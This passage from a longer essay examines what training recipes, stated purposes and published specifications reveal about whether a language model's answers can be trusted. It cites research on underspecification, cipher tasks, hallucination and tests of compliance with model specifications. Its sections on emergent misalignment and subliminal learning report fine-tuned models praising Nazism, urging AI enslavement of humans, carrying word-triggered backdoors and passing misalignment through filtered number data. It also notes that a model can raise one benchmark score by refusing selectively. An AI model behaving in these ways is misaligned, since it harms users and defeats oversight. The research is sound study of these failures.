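One of their experiments used BERT, an early language model with 340 million weights. They pretrained it five times on the same text, then fine-tuned each of the five versions 20 times to identify whom a pronoun refers to. All 100 models scored between 96.0 and 96.5 per cent on the standard test. The researchers then tested them on sentences that mention a person by profession and whose wording makes clear whom the pronoun refers to. In "The mechanic phoned the customer because she had finished the repair", for example, "she" has to be the mechanic. A model that relies on stereotypes will be less likely to pick the mechanic for "she" than for "he". For each model, the researchers measured how closely this effect of gender correlated with the actual share of women in each profession. The correlation ranged from 0.26 to 0.51 across the models. Scores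 on the standard test barely predicted which models relied more on stereotypes (the rank correlation was 0.08, with a margin of error that included zero).

This differs from a fault that comes from the data. D'Amour and colleagues mention a network for diagnosing skin cancer that relied on the ink doctors had used to mark suspicious spots. Any network trained on those photographs would score better by using the ink, so somebody who knew about the ink could have predicted the fault. In the pronoun experiment, all 100 models had the same data and training method, so nobody could have used these to predict which models relied most on stereotypes.

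The same study shows how underspecification affects a model's operating range. Ten models for detecting diabetic eye disease differed only in their random starting weights for fine-tuning. Accuracy varied more between models on photographs from a type of camera missing from the training data than on the standard test. Two of the models assigned probabilities almost identically for the four familiar camera types but quite differently for the new one. A hospital that bought the new camera would have needed to test its particular model on photographs from that camera.

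BERT is small and old by current standards, so newer experiments matter here. In *Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization*, Yang and Park (2026) trained 278 small transformers that differed only in their random seeds. The training text consisted of statements about 5,175 cities, such as the distance between two of them, with code numbers in place of the cities' names. All 278 models finished pretraining with losses within 5 per cent of one another. Yang and Park then fine-tuned them on a new task, giving the angle between two lines that each joined a pair of cities. In each fine-tuning example, the four cities were either all in the Americas or all in the rest of the world. On test questions that mixed the two groups, the models' best accuracy ranged from 7 to 50 per cent, and only 15 of the 278 reached 30 per cent. Choosing the models with the lowest loss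 hardly helped, since only two of the 27 with the lowest loss were among those 15.

To find the cause, Yang and Park trained a poor model to imitate the outputs of a very good one. This raised the two models' agreement on next tokens from 81 per cent to 83 or 84 per cent, but the poor model still failed the mixed questions. When they instead trained it to copy the good model's internal representation of the cities, its accuracy rose to about 28 per cent. Two models can therefore behave almost identically on familiar text while differing in a way that determines how they handle something new. The cities are artificial and the models are tiny, but the copying experiment also worked in Pythia-160M and Pythia-410M, two small models of real language. On ordinary language tests, *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds on Fine-Tuning* (2025) found that accuracy on many tasks varied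 noticeably across five random seeds, and no seed was best on every task.

Including the random seed in the recipe doesn't help anyone predict the model's behaviour. Training with the same seed, data and hardware would in principle produce the same model every time, but the only known way to find out how a seed affects behaviour is to carry out the training and look. Yang and Park combined the starting weights of one run with the data order of another. They found that a run's success didn't predict how well its starting weights would do with other data orders, or how well its data order would do with other starting weights. Someone who has read a recipe and seen a test score knows that the model belongs to a set whose members may differ widely on unfamiliar questions. D'Amour and colleagues conclude that the result of such a test describes one set of weights and should not be credited to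 the architecture or the learning method.

### Narrow training with broad effects

A training recipe can also give much the same result each time, even when nobody expected that result. In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* (2026), Betley, Warncke and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 coding tasks in which every answer contained an undisclosed security flaw. As expected, the tuned model wrote insecure code more than 80 per cent of the time on similar tasks. But it also sometimes answered harmless questions unrelated to programming with praise of Nazi ideology, dangerous advice or statements that AIs should enslave humans. On a set of selected questions, about 20 per cent of its answers were of this kind, compared with none from the original model. With the newer GPT-4.1, the rate was about 50 per cent. Betley and colleagues, who first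 reported the result in February 2025, named the effect emergent misalignment.

Their control experiments rule out several simple explanations. Models tuned on secure code did not change in this way, so fine-tuning on code was not enough to cause the effect. Models tuned to comply with harmful requests did not either, so the effect was not just a loss of the ability to refuse. The most informative control kept the insecure answers but changed the requests so that the user explicitly asked for flawed code, for example to teach a security class. That model did not become broadly misaligned either. Betley and colleagues suggest that the effect depends on the intention the answers seem to express. They also found it in a model that had only been pretrained before they tuned it, so it does not depend on the training that turns a model into an assistant.

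A careful reader of this training recipe would have predicted the insecure code but not the model's other misbehavior. Knowing the topic of the data would not have been enough, because training on the same code did harm or no harm depending on a sentence in the accompanying request. Ordinary testing would not reliably have caught the problem either, because Betley and colleagues could produce models that misbehaved only when a trigger, such as a certain word, appeared in the user's message. They also found that models gave misaligned answers more often when asked to answer in the form of computer code. A company that adapts a chatbot and tests it only in plain conversation could therefore miss a fault that appears when its software requires a different format.

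The size of the effect is less certain than its existence. The main test used eight questions, and another AI model judged the answers. The effect was nearly absent in weaker models, and most of the training sets that produced it were at least partly written by AI. Betley and colleagues accept that their tests may not predict harm in practical use. They also cite Wang and colleagues, who found that the effect appeared only when at least 75 per cent of the code examples were insecure.

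Chance also seems to play a smaller part in emergent misalignment than in the differences between Yang and Park's models. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) varied the learning schedule to see whether the same narrow training could produce a better-behaved model. They found no strong case of a better-behaved model that had learned the task equally well. They also found that the network's internal activity on the test questions, recorded before the narrow training, could predict how its answers to those questions would score afterwards. The outcome was therefore partly predictable, but the prediction relied on measurements of the network rather than a description of its training. Someone who sees insecure code in a training set now has a reason for concern that nobody had in 2024, because researchers now know about the effect.

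### Traits that pass through unrelated data

Even a reader who inspects every training example can fail to see what a model will learn from them. In *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*, Cloud, Le and colleagues (2026) instructed a small version of GPT-4.1 to love owls and then had it continue lists of numbers. They discarded every reply that contained anything except properly formatted numbers, then fine-tuned a fresh copy of the same model on 10,000 of the rest. The copy named the owl as its favourite animal 12 per cent of the time before this training and more than 60 per cent of the time afterwards. They named this effect subliminal learning. Numbers from a model without the instruction, or from models told to love a different animal, did not produce it.

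They then repeated the experiment with a more serious trait, misalignment. The teacher, the model that wrote the numbers, was GPT-4.1 after training on insecure code. They removed 34 numbers with unpleasant associations, such as 666. The student trained on what remained gave misaligned answers almost 10 per cent of the time, while students of well-behaved teachers stayed below 1 per cent. The rate was about 8 per cent when the teacher instead wrote solutions to school mathematics problems, even though the researchers had removed all wrong answers and anything an AI judge flagged as suspicious.

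Hidden references to owls are unlikely to explain this. Putting the number lists in the model's prompt, instead of training on them, did not change its preferences. The trait also generally passed only between models that began from the same weights, whereas a meaningful clue in the numbers should have worked on other models too. GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o did affect each other, but they reportedly began from the same weights.

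Cloud and colleagues also prove a theorem that shows why shared starting weights matter. Suppose that teacher and student begin with the same weights and the teacher's training moves its weights by a small amount Δ. On any set of inputs, this changes the teacher's outputs by about JΔ, where J is a matrix recording how much each output changes with each weight. In the simplest case, the student learns by reducing the squared difference between its outputs and the teacher's, and its first small step is in the direction JᵀJΔ. To see whether the student is moving the teacher's way, we multiply the two movements together:

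Δ · JᵀJΔ = |JΔ|²

Because a square can't be negative, the student moves at least partly in the teacher's direction, or at worst at right angles to it, whatever the inputs were about. If the student starts from different weights, the two movements no longer share the same J, and this result is not guaranteed. The theorem covers one small step, whereas real training takes many steps on filtered text, so it explains why traits can pass this way but doesn't predict how strongly.

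Attempts to repeat the work have given mixed results. Van der Weijden and colleagues confirmed the effect in two freely available models, Alibaba's Qwen and Google's Gemma. After training on numbers from a teacher told to love Donald Trump, Qwen named him in about 78 per cent of its answers, compared with 0.06 per cent after training on ordinary numbers. But Qwen became less likely to name elephants, dogs or tigers after training on numbers meant to promote them, and a third model, Ministral, showed almost no effect. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) cites two later papers for the view that the phenomenon is brittle. According to *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* (2026), one group argues that it is an artefact of LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains a small set of added weights. Van der Weijden and colleagues used LoRA, so their results don't rule this out. Another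 group has reported transfer between different architectures when the teacher writes ordinary language instead of numbers, which would make the problem wider than Cloud and colleagues thought.

Ordinary language can carry a trait between copies of one model. In *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (2026), a teacher model that favoured dolphins paraphrased text faithfully, and students trained on the paraphrases became about 19 percentage points more likely to favour dolphins. The increase was almost as large when the text explicitly contradicted that preference.

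If these results hold up, a description of the training data is incomplete unless it includes which model wrote the data and what that model was like. Companies often train new models on the output of older ones. Anyone who knows that a chatbot learned from an earlier version has reason to ask about that version's faults, even if every training example looks harmless.

### Hearts and eyes

As with learned systems, nobody specified the heart or chose its parts for known functions, yet doctors take the design stance towards it. They know what valves are for, so they can predict that a leaking valve will let blood flow backwards. If natural selection can produce things that we understand by their functions, it seems training should be able to as well.

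The comparison is good, but doctors did not start out knowing how the heart works. For well over a thousand years, European physicians followed Galen, who thought the liver made new blood and the body used it up. In 1628 William Harvey argued that the heart pumps the same blood in a circuit, partly because he estimated that it expels more in half an hour than the whole body contains. He and his successors could work this out because one human heart is much like another and hearts had not changed since Galen's day. Doctors can take the design stance towards the heart because of that research. Engineers could take it towards the thermometer from the start because they had put the parts together for reasons they already knew.

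Researchers have less time to study learned systems, which are also less uniform. Companies replace large models within months or a few years, and Yang and Park's experiments suggest that two networks made from the same recipe can represent the same facts differently. In genetic programming, a computer mutates and recombines pieces of code and keeps the programs that perform best. Creel makes the similar point that people may know what class of algorithm has evolved this way without knowing the algorithm itself.

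However, researchers can study a network in ways that Harvey could not study a heart. They can record every number in it, rerun it on the same question, or copy a representation from one model into another, as Yang and Park did. Such work may eventually reveal enough of the learned mechanism to support the design stance towards particular networks, but each result has to come from inspecting a network and may not apply to its successor.

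The function of a heart is to pump blood because animals whose hearts pumped well survived. By the same reasoning, the function of a network's parts is to predict text and earn high scores, because training favours weights that do so. The tenant needs a true answer about her lease. Answers that are likely or score well are often true, but knowing that training has made a network good at producing them does not by itself justify her in expecting a true one.

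### What the recipe still settles

How a model is built and trained still narrows what it is likely to do. All 100 of the BERT models were good at working out what pronouns referred to in ordinary text, and anyone who had seen the ordinary test scores of ten could safely have predicted the eleventh's. Ratti makes a similar argument against Humphreys, that scientists keep meaningful control over important parts of a machine learning system even when they cannot interpret its representations.

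The way a model was trained can be especially informative about what it will fail to do. In a further experiment, Yang and Park removed from the training text every statement that connected a city in the Americas with a city elsewhere. In all 30 fine-tuning runs on models trained this way, accuracy on the mixed questions stayed between 5 and 20 per cent. Adding the missing connections later, through ordinary fine-tuning, did not fix the problem. Only copying the representation from a model trained on the full text did. Someone who knew what was missing from the data would have been right to distrust these models on the mixed questions without testing them.

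The range of outcomes can serve as a reference class. Fifteen of the 278 runs reached 30 per cent accuracy on the mixed questions, so someone who knows only that a model came from Yang and Park's original recipe should give it about a 5 per cent chance of doing the same. This rate could be measured only because the models were small enough to train hundreds of times. Repeating a large chatbot's pretraining that often would be prohibitively expensive, so nobody has measured the range of outcomes for the recipe behind the tenant's chatbot.

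## What a system's stated purpose can justify

The purpose that makers state for a system is usually the easiest design information to get. The tenant with the lease can't find out how her chatbot's training might have turned out differently, but she can learn in a few minutes whether its maker intends it to give accurate answers. Most of the philosophical work on what such statements can justify concerns systems that make or advise on decisions about people, such as whether to refuse a loan or grant parole, but some of it also applies to her question.

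### Practical reasons and the double standard

In 2018 a committee of the House of Lords proposed that nobody should deploy an AI system with a substantial effect on people's lives unless it could give a full and satisfactory explanation of its decisions, even if this meant delay. Zerilli, Knott and colleagues (2019), in *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making*, object that nobody asks this much of a judge. The reasons a judge gives for a sentence don't describe what went on in her brain, and they may not be why she chose it. Zerilli and colleagues cite research in which prejudicial publicity affected judges and jurors similarly. They also quote a researcher who thinks lenders decide largely on how much they like an applicant in the first few seconds.

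People accept the judge's reasons anyway, because they want to know what justified the action. Such reasons belong to the intentional stance. If Mary stays in on Saturday because she is saving for a house, her belief about her budget and her wish for a house explain the decision, and a brain scan would add nothing that her friends want to know. Zerilli and colleagues conclude that people should explain an algorithm's decisions in the same way, rather than describe its inner workings. A car insurer might tell a driver that her many night trips raised her predicted risk of an accident, or that she would have qualified for the cheapest rate if she had done no more than 10 per cent of her driving at night.

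Where the stakes are high, as in parole decisions, Zerilli and colleagues want regular reviews of how well both people and machines perform. They would also accept a stricter standard for machines that became much more accurate and less discriminatory than people.

Zerilli and colleagues' argument is about reasons for acting, which they separate from reasons for believing. An insurer has to set a price for every driver, and it can defend a driver's price by pointing to sensible factors even if that driver never has an accident. But a tenant who asks a chatbot about her lease wants to know whether the answer is true. An experiment that Zerilli and colleagues cite suggests that plausible reasons are a poor guide to whether an answer is true. People waiting for a photocopier were more willing to let someone push in if she gave a reason, even one as empty as having to make copies. A chatbot can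 give a reasonable-sounding justification for a wrong answer as easily as for a right one.

### What talk of beliefs leaves out

The philosophers Mario Günther and Atoosa Kasirzadeh replied to Zerilli and colleagues in 2022 with two arguments. The first concerns Lion Air Flight 610, a Boeing 737 MAX that crashed in October 2018 (Günther and Kasirzadeh give the year as 2017), killing 189 people. Described from the intentional stance, the flight software believed that the nose was too high and decided to push it down. That description doesn't help anyone prevent another crash, because it leaves out that the software relied heavily on a single sensor, which had failed. Somebody who knows the design can see why the "belief" was false and what to change.

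Günther and Kasirzadeh add that engineers can redesign software far more easily than anyone can rewire a brain. This makes people more responsible for what software does, which is a reason to hold it to a higher standard of transparency by default. They accept that other considerations can outweigh this default, for instance when it would stop people from using a powerful but opaque system that could bring a breakthrough.

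The crash is less of a problem for Zerilli and colleagues than it first appears, because they also recommend explanations that state what would have had to be different for the decision to change, like the one about night driving. "If this one sensor had read correctly, the software would not have pushed the nose down" is such an explanation, and it identifies the fault. But an investigator would need to know from the design that the software relied on the sensor before thinking to ask what would have happened if it had read correctly. Engineers had also specified the software in this example. In a trained network, there may be no design decision that corresponds to relying on one sensor, so an investigator could read every design document without finding the fault.

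The second argument deals with trained networks directly. Günther and Kasirzadeh imagine a network that takes in 1,200 numbers, each giving the colour of a pixel, and reports whether the picture contains a dog. Training might lead it to rely on a quantity such as

x₁⁷ · (1/x₂³) · x₄ · ∛x₅

This quantity doesn't correspond to any belief we could put into words. The network might have given a different answer if the second pixel had been blue, but the same change might make no difference in the next picture. Dennett allows the intentional stance only where it predicts behaviour reliably, and Günther and Kasirzadeh argue that it does not do so here. Researchers can build a simpler model that imitates the network and use it to explain an answer in terms people understand, but the explanation may not describe how the network produced that answer.

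This shows that we may be unable to state the network's reasons. The intentional stance can still be useful, because if the network is accurate, we can predict that it will report a dog when shown one. Günther and Kasirzadeh conclude that we have to explain such networks from the design stance rather than the intentional stance. But an engineer who looks inside the network finds the same baffling quantity, because nobody knows the algorithm it has learned, so it lacks what Creel calls functional transparency. Until someone works out the algorithm, the only design information available is what the makers wanted and how they trained the network.

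In *Against the Double Standard Argument in AI Ethics*, Hill grants that machines may be as transparent as people but denies that we should therefore be equally content with both. He argues that human thinking is opaque in much the same way in everyone and has changed little over a long time, so we have a fair idea of what it will lead people to do. AI systems, by contrast, develop quickly, from very different data and with different goals. A network may therefore find new ways to discriminate and to hide it, whereas an official's prejudice is predictable. His most dramatic example, taken from writers who regard AI as a threat to human survival, is a machine that turns the universe into paper clips, which no human official would decide to do.

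Hill's argument doesn't depend on the paper clips. The hundred BERT models that D'Amour and colleagues trained were all trained the same way but still differed in how much they relied on stereotypes, which is the kind of variety that worries him. But his argument doesn't show that the remedy has to be an explanation. He accepts that the difference between people and machines might disappear if there were only one kind of opaque AI, if it changed as slowly as we do, and if people had observed it for a long time. A long record of performance could then reassure people even if nobody understood how the system worked.

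### Design publicity and a readmission score

An explanation like the insurer's rests on the assumption that night driving should count. Loi, Ferrario and Viganò (2020) point out in *Transparency as design publicity* that it gives the driver no information about whether the insurer should judge people by such factors. It can also hide discrimination, because a postcode can stand in for race even when race is not one of the factors. They propose that makers publish a system's goal and how they pursued it, in enough detail for the public to dispute their choices. They call this design publicity and base it on Dennett's design stance.

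Suppose a hospital trains a network to give patients a readmission score when they go home, and sends a nurse to visit those with the highest scores, hoping that fewer will have to come back.

Value transparency requires the hospital to state its goal, why the goal is worth pursuing, and for whom. The hospital might want to spare patients a relapse or avoid a financial penalty for readmissions. These goals can conflict, since a hospital could avoid penalties by discouraging sick people from returning. The hospital should also state any constraint it accepted, such as serving all ethnic groups equally well.

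Translation transparency requires the hospital to state what the programmers turned the goal into. Suppose they trained the network to predict whether a patient would make an unplanned return to the same hospital within 30 days. A patient who relapses and goes to a different hospital, or who dies at home, would then count as a success. The hospital would also have to publish how it weighs a missed relapse against an unnecessary visit. If it promised fairness, it would have to say which mathematical definition of fairness it used, because a system often can't satisfy all of the definitions at once.

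Performance transparency requires the hospital to publish how well the score achieves the goal and how it tested this. Suppose the hospital tried the score on 1,000 past patients whose records it had kept out of the training data, 150 of whom had returned within 30 days. The score selected 200 patients for a visit, including 90 of the 150. A random choice of 200 patients would have included about 30 of those who returned.

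These results can justify using the score to choose which patients nurses visit, if the visits help and the hospital can afford them. Nurses would reach three times as many of the patients who need visits as they would by choosing at random. Of the 200 patients the score picked out, 90, or 45 per cent, came back within 30 days. A doctor can reasonably believe that a patient it picks out has about a 45 per cent chance of returning, as long as she resembles the patients in the test. The results don't justify believing that she will return, because that belief would be false more often than true.

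Loi and colleagues add a fourth requirement, consistency transparency, which is proof that the hospital applies the same rule to everyone, with no exception for, say, the head physician's son. The hospital would have to announce any change to the rule, including one that came from retraining the network. They draw on the political philosopher John Rawls, who held that an outcome can be just because a just procedure produced it. If the score has a justified design and the hospital applies it consistently, the hospital has treated a patient justly even if she gets no visit and relapses a week later.

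This defends the hospital's decision but does not settle what the patient should have believed about her health. That depends mostly on the system's measured performance, which is a record, not design information. The published goal and its translation still help her doctor interpret the record. Without them, he would not know that the 45 per cent is the chance of a return to this hospital. The chance of a relapse is higher if some patients who relapse go elsewhere.

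### Functions fixed by designers and by history

A system's makers can also choose a bad standard for it. Simion and Kelp (2023), in *Trustworthy artificial intelligence*, imagine a cancer-detection program whose design leaves it unable to recognise the most ordinary tumours. It does what its design requires, yet it is plainly less trustworthy than a normal one.

Simion and Kelp distinguish an artefact's design function, which comes from its designers' intentions, from its etiological function, which comes from a history of success, as the heart's function does. Knives have the etiological function of cutting because past knives cut, this benefited people, and the benefit helps explain why there are still knives. When the two functions conflict, Simion and Kelp give priority to the etiological one. Cancer-detection programs continue to exist partly because they recognise tumours, so one that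 can't recognise them falls short, whatever its designers intended. On this account, a system is trustworthy to the extent that it is disposed to do what its functions require, and it doesn't need goodwill.

If this is right, a maker can't lower the standard by declaring a modest purpose. Suppose a company labelled its chatbot "for entertainment only", but companies kept making chatbots like it because people relied on their answers. Giving true answers would then be part of the chatbot's function, and the label would not excuse false answers.

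The two kinds of function also differ as evidence that a thing works. A design function doesn't imply any success, and Simion and Kelp note that the Museum of Failed Inventions is full of things with design functions. An etiological function does imply that earlier things of the same kind worked well enough for people to keep making them, which is some reason to expect the next one to work. But this reason rests on how earlier things performed, and a new network may resemble its predecessors much less than a new knife resembles earlier knives.

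Several philosophers have challenged the account. Carter (2023), in *Simion and Kelp on trustworthy AI*, argues that it suits cancer detection systems, whose function is to represent something accurately, but that most AI systems have other kinds of function. He writes that ChatGPT's makers optimised it for conversational fluency, even where that conflicts with accuracy. The function of YouTube's recommender system is to keep people watching, and researchers have found that it recommends conspiracy theories disproportionately. If all functions count, the recommender is fully trustworthy as long as it keeps people watching. If only representational functions count, then AlphaCode, a DeepMind program that writes computer code, can't be trustworthy either, and Carter doubts that it should be classed with the recommender.

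Kelp and Simion (2024), in *Trustworthy AI*, reply that their account is primarily about trustworthiness to do a particular thing. The recommender is trustworthy at keeping people watching but not at preventing conspiracy theories. They extend the account to trustworthiness in a role, such as a babysitter's, and the role need not be a good one. A gangster's readiness to carry out a killing counts towards his being a trustworthy gang member. Rune Nyrup, who had raised a similar worry, suggested that an AI system's obligations should come from the norms that ought to govern its role in a social practice, such as medical diagnosis. Kelp and Simion answer that moral norms of this kind govern how people should use or modify a system but don't affect how trustworthy it is.

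Other critics doubt that a machine can have obligations or be trustworthy. Dong-yong Choi denies that having a function creates an obligation. Kelp and Simion reply that the obligation applies only when the thing is running in normal conditions, so a satnav that nobody installs has not failed an obligation. Song (2023), in *Network of AI and trustworthy*, would place trust in the whole network of people and machines, and requires the technology to be reliable and the people to be trustworthy. Kelp and Simion object that a network can treat a group unjustly even when every person in it means well and every machine works.

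Kelp and Simion's answer to Carter is a reasonable account of the word "trustworthy", but it means that a system can be fully trustworthy at its function without giving anyone a reason to believe its output. The tenant first needs to know whether her chatbot's functions include giving true answers. Carter's description of ChatGPT from early 2023 is now somewhat dated, since makers also train their models on automatic checks of sums and code. But no such check can establish what her lease allows, so fluency may still count for more in such answers.

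### Specifications for language models

Some chatbot makers now publish long documents about how their models should behave, such as OpenAI's Model Spec and Anthropic's constitution for Claude. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* describes the Model Spec as a formal framework for how models should follow instructions, resolve conflicts, respect users' freedom and behave safely. The Model Spec also covers honesty and factual accuracy.

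The tenant can learn from such a document what trade-offs the makers intended, and this helps her interpret an answer, much as the specification helps her interpret a thermometer reading. The Model Spec ranks the sources of a model's instructions, and it generally places the business that deploys a chatbot above the person using it. If her landlord's letting agency runs the chatbot, she knows that the agency's instructions may have shaped the answer.

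But OpenAI presents the Model Spec as an aim. *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) calls it a "north star" and says that the company keeps adjusting its systems to bring them closer to it. The evals are a set of tests that OpenAI published in March 2026 to measure how well its models follow the document.

Rhodes and Singer (2026), in *BMMS*, made such a measurement from outside. They work at a company called Confidential Core AI. They took individual rules from eleven published documents and kept those that an AI assistant could obey or break in a single response. About 68 per cent of the rules in OpenAI's and Anthropic's documents qualified. Only about 25 per cent of those in financial conduct regulations did, because regulations mostly impose duties on firms. For each rule, the models faced a direct request, a request set within a scenario, a borderline case and a message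 that pressed them to break the rule. An AI judge marked each response 0 if it complied, 0.5 if it was marginal and 1 if it broke the rule. The overall score is

1 − Σwᵢvᵢ / Σwᵢ

where vᵢ is the average mark for rule i, and the weight wᵢ is 5 for a strict rule and 1.5 for a softer one. A model that always broke one strict rule and always kept one soft rule would score 1 − 5/6.5, or 0.23.

The models scored between 0.55 and 0.88. By one count, GPT-4o failed 70.7 per cent of the strict rules that applied to it in OpenAI's Model Spec, whereas two Claude models failed 0.0 and 9.1 per cent of those in theirs. These levels are uncertain. The main judge was Claude Opus 4.5, an Anthropic model. When judges from two other companies marked the same responses, the models stayed in the same order, but a single model's score could differ by as much as 0.22 between judges. GPT-4o dates from 2024, and OpenAI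 has revised the Model Spec since, so some of its failures may come from testing an old model against newer rules. The scoring also leaves out requests that a model declined, so a model can raise its score by refusing selectively. Rhodes and Singer also left out 88 rules that they could not test without asking for prohibited content, which may lower the scores because models tend to obey rules of that kind best.

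Rhodes and Singer also tested each company's document on the other company's models and on models from unrelated companies. After adjusting for how demanding each document was, they did not detect that models followed their own maker's document better than other models did, though they could have missed a small advantage. The two documents may also share many requirements, such as honesty, which other companies train for as well. Either way, the tenant would learn little about how her chatbot differs from its competitors by reading its document.

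Earlier work also found that models do not reliably follow their makers' guidelines. *SpecEval* (2025) had each company's model judge its own responses against that company's guidelines, and found that compliance differed by nearly 20 per cent between companies. Averaging the verdicts of models from three companies gave similar scores, so the choice of judge seems to have mattered less there. How researchers question the models matters too. *How Well Do Models Follow Their Constitutions?* divided the two companies' documents into about 400 testable statements and put models under pressure over several turns of conversation. These long conversations missed some failures, so the study also searched for failures in single replies.

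Makers use these documents in training, so they are better evidence than a marketing slogan. *Transparency into Model Spec Adherence*, from the AI governance research organisation GovAI, distinguishes evidence about how models behave from evidence about the process developers follow, and finds significant gaps in both. One of its examples, OpenAI's account of how GPT-4o came to flatter its users, shows that a maker can release a model that departs from its published intentions.

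A statement that her chatbot is meant to be accurate should raise the tenant's confidence in what it says about leases only to the extent that makers of accurate chatbots are more likely to publish such a statement than makers of inaccurate ones. Nearly all makers would publish it in either case. Suppose that 95 in 100 makers of accurate chatbots would do so, and 90 in 100 makers of inaccurate ones. If she was 50 per cent confident that hers was accurate, the statement should raise her confidence to 0.95/(0.95 + 0.90), or about 51 per cent. A claim that outsiders can check, such as a published error rate on questions about leases, would be more informative, because makers of inaccurate chatbots have more to lose by making it. If 60 in 100 makers of accurate chatbots would publish one, and only 20 in 100 makers of inaccurate ones, her confidence should rise from 50 to 75 per cent.

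The statement of purpose is therefore weak evidence that the chatbot's answer about the dog is right, but it sets a standard for judging the answer. If the chatbot invented a lease clause, it failed at something its maker said it should do, and the maker can't reply that accuracy was never the aim.

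## What training data and objectives reveal about likely errors

Knowing how her chatbot was trained can help the tenant work out which of its answers are likely to be wrong, whereas a published promise of accuracy does not.

Biologists reason in a similar way about animals. Clark's nutcracker buries thousands of seeds a year and digs them up months later, so one would expect it to have a good memory for places, even without examining its brain. In memory tests it does better than the scrub jay, which relies much less on buried seeds. *Embers of Autoregression* (McCoy, Yao et al., 2023) uses this example to argue that people can predict a language model's strengths and weaknesses from the problem it was trained to solve.

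### From next-word prediction to a forecast

McCoy and colleagues expected next-word prediction, which takes up most of a language model's training, to affect the model's behavior even when people use it for something else. A model should do better at common tasks than at equally difficult rare ones, because it has seen more examples of the common ones. It should also do better when the correct answer is a likely piece of text, even if the task has only one correct answer. They expected likely wording in the input to help too, but less.

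The prediction about likely answers follows from Bayes' rule. The probability of an output given an input is proportional to

P(input | output) × P(output)

Only one message fits a text written in cipher, so the first factor, how well a message fits the coded text, should determine the answer. But a network that has learned the cipher imperfectly will treat several messages as possible fits, and then the second factor, how common each message is as text, helps to decide between them. Suppose the coded text fits "owl" three times as well as "own", but "own" is a thousand times more likely to follow "Are they now building a bridge of their". Multiplying the two factors makes "own" about 333 times as likely as "owl". GPT-4 made this mistake when McCoy and colleagues gave it a coded version of the sentence with "owl".

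A shift cipher moves every letter a fixed number of places along the alphabet. All 25 possible shifts are about equally hard to decode, but people use some more often than others. Online forums hide spoilers with a shift of 13, Julius Caesar used a shift of 3, and a shift of 1 is the obvious example for explaining how the cipher works. In 2023 GPT-4 decoded 82 per cent of sentences with a shift of 1, 76 per cent with a shift of 3 and about half with a shift of 13. It scored below 3 per cent on every other shift, including 2, where a person who could decode shifts of 1 and 3 would be very unlikely to fail.

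With a shift of 13, GPT-4 decoded 51 per cent of ordinary news sentences but only 13 per cent of jumbled ones. When it did badly, its answers drifted towards familiar text. Given one sentence with a shift of 10, about a university professor who had founded a newspaper, it produced the beginning of Hamlet's "To be or not to be". Its scores on other tasks followed the same pattern:

| Task | Common task or likely answer | Rare task or unlikely answer |
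|---|---|---|
| Form an acronym | From first letters: 76% | From second letters: 3% |
| Sort a list of words | Alphabetically: 80% | In reverse: 32% |
| Calculate from a formula | Multiply by 9/5 and add 32 (Celsius to Fahrenheit): 33% | Multiply by 7/5 and add 31: 0% |
| Put reversed words back in order | Answer is a normal sentence: 97% | Answer is a jumbled sentence: 53% |

To test whether sorting in reverse is harder in itself, McCoy and colleagues had GPT-4 sort numbers, because web pages mention ascending and descending order about equally often. It scored 82 per cent for ascending order and 80 per cent for descending, so its difficulty with sorting words in reverse probably came from how rarely people do that.

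These scores are weak evidence of how often GPT-4 was wrong in general, because McCoy and colleagues chose tasks on which they expected it to struggle. They claimed only that some tasks are harder for such models than others. Some of their predictions were also wrong. A shift of 13 was by far the most common in the public collection of web text they used in place of GPT-4's training data, yet GPT-4 did better with shifts of 1 and 3. The probability of the input text made little difference in most tasks, and in some counting tests GPT-4 did slightly worse on more probable inputs.

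### What reasoning models changed

The 2023 scores are now out of date. In 2024 OpenAI released o1-preview, a model it had trained by reinforcement learning to work through a problem in steps before answering. McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024) repeated some of their tests on it in *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*. The gap in accuracy between common and rare tasks mostly closed. The model formed acronyms from first letters with 100 per cent accuracy and from second letters with 99.9 per cent.

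o1-preview was still more accurate when the correct answer was a likely piece of text. On shift ciphers, its accuracy ranged from 47 per cent for the least likely sentences to 92 per cent for the most likely. The gap between common and rare tasks also reappeared when the researchers made the tasks harder, such as by having the model sort words that all began with "i". Even where accuracy was equal, the model sometimes produced far more intermediate text for the rare version.

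A December 2024 test of GPT-4o, a model without this kind of training, gave similar results. Musawi and Lu (2025), in *Towards Contamination Resistant Benchmarks*, found that it decoded all of their ordinary English texts with a shift of 3, 80 per cent with a shift of 6 and 68 per cent with a shift of 9. When they replaced the English with nonsense words, its score for a shift of 3 fell to 28 per cent. They suggest that it had memorised how some English words look in that cipher. They used only 25 texts of each kind, so the percentages are rough.

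The expectation that a reasoning model will fail at unusual shifts is out of date. *Strategy-Induct* (Chen, Huang and Chen, 2026) tested OpenAI's o3-mini on all 25 shifts with a simple step-by-step prompt, and it scored between 93.6 and 98.4 per cent, depending on its effort setting. All the answers were seven-letter strings that are common in text, so the test doesn't measure whether unlikely answers still cause trouble. *CipherBank* (2025), a larger set of code-breaking problems, found many wrongly decoded names. This fits the forecast that unlikely answers cause errors, since names are often unlikely pieces of text. Models released since then may have closed this gap too.

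Chen and colleagues also found a failure that nobody would have expected from next-word prediction. When they used a different prompt to tell o3-mini to work out a strategy first, its score at the highest effort setting fell from 98.4 to 24.6 per cent, apparently because its answers were in the wrong format.

### Facts that appear once in the training data

Many people ask chatbots for facts. McCoy and colleagues asked GPT-4 for the birthdays of public figures whose birthdays were all on Wikipedia. It was right for 99 per cent of the people mentioned most often on web pages and 23 per cent of those mentioned least.

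In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) offer a theory of hallucinations, which they define as plausible falsehoods. They asked the language model DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave three different dates, all wrong.

Their theory begins with an easier job than writing. Imagine a program that has to label statements as valid or wrong. Half of the statements are valid ones from the training text, and half are plausible errors picked at random. Any language model can do this job if we label a statement valid whenever the model gives it a probability above 1/E, where E is the number of plausible errors. Kalai and colleagues prove that

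rate of errors in writing ≥ 2 × (rate of errors in labelling) − V/E − δ

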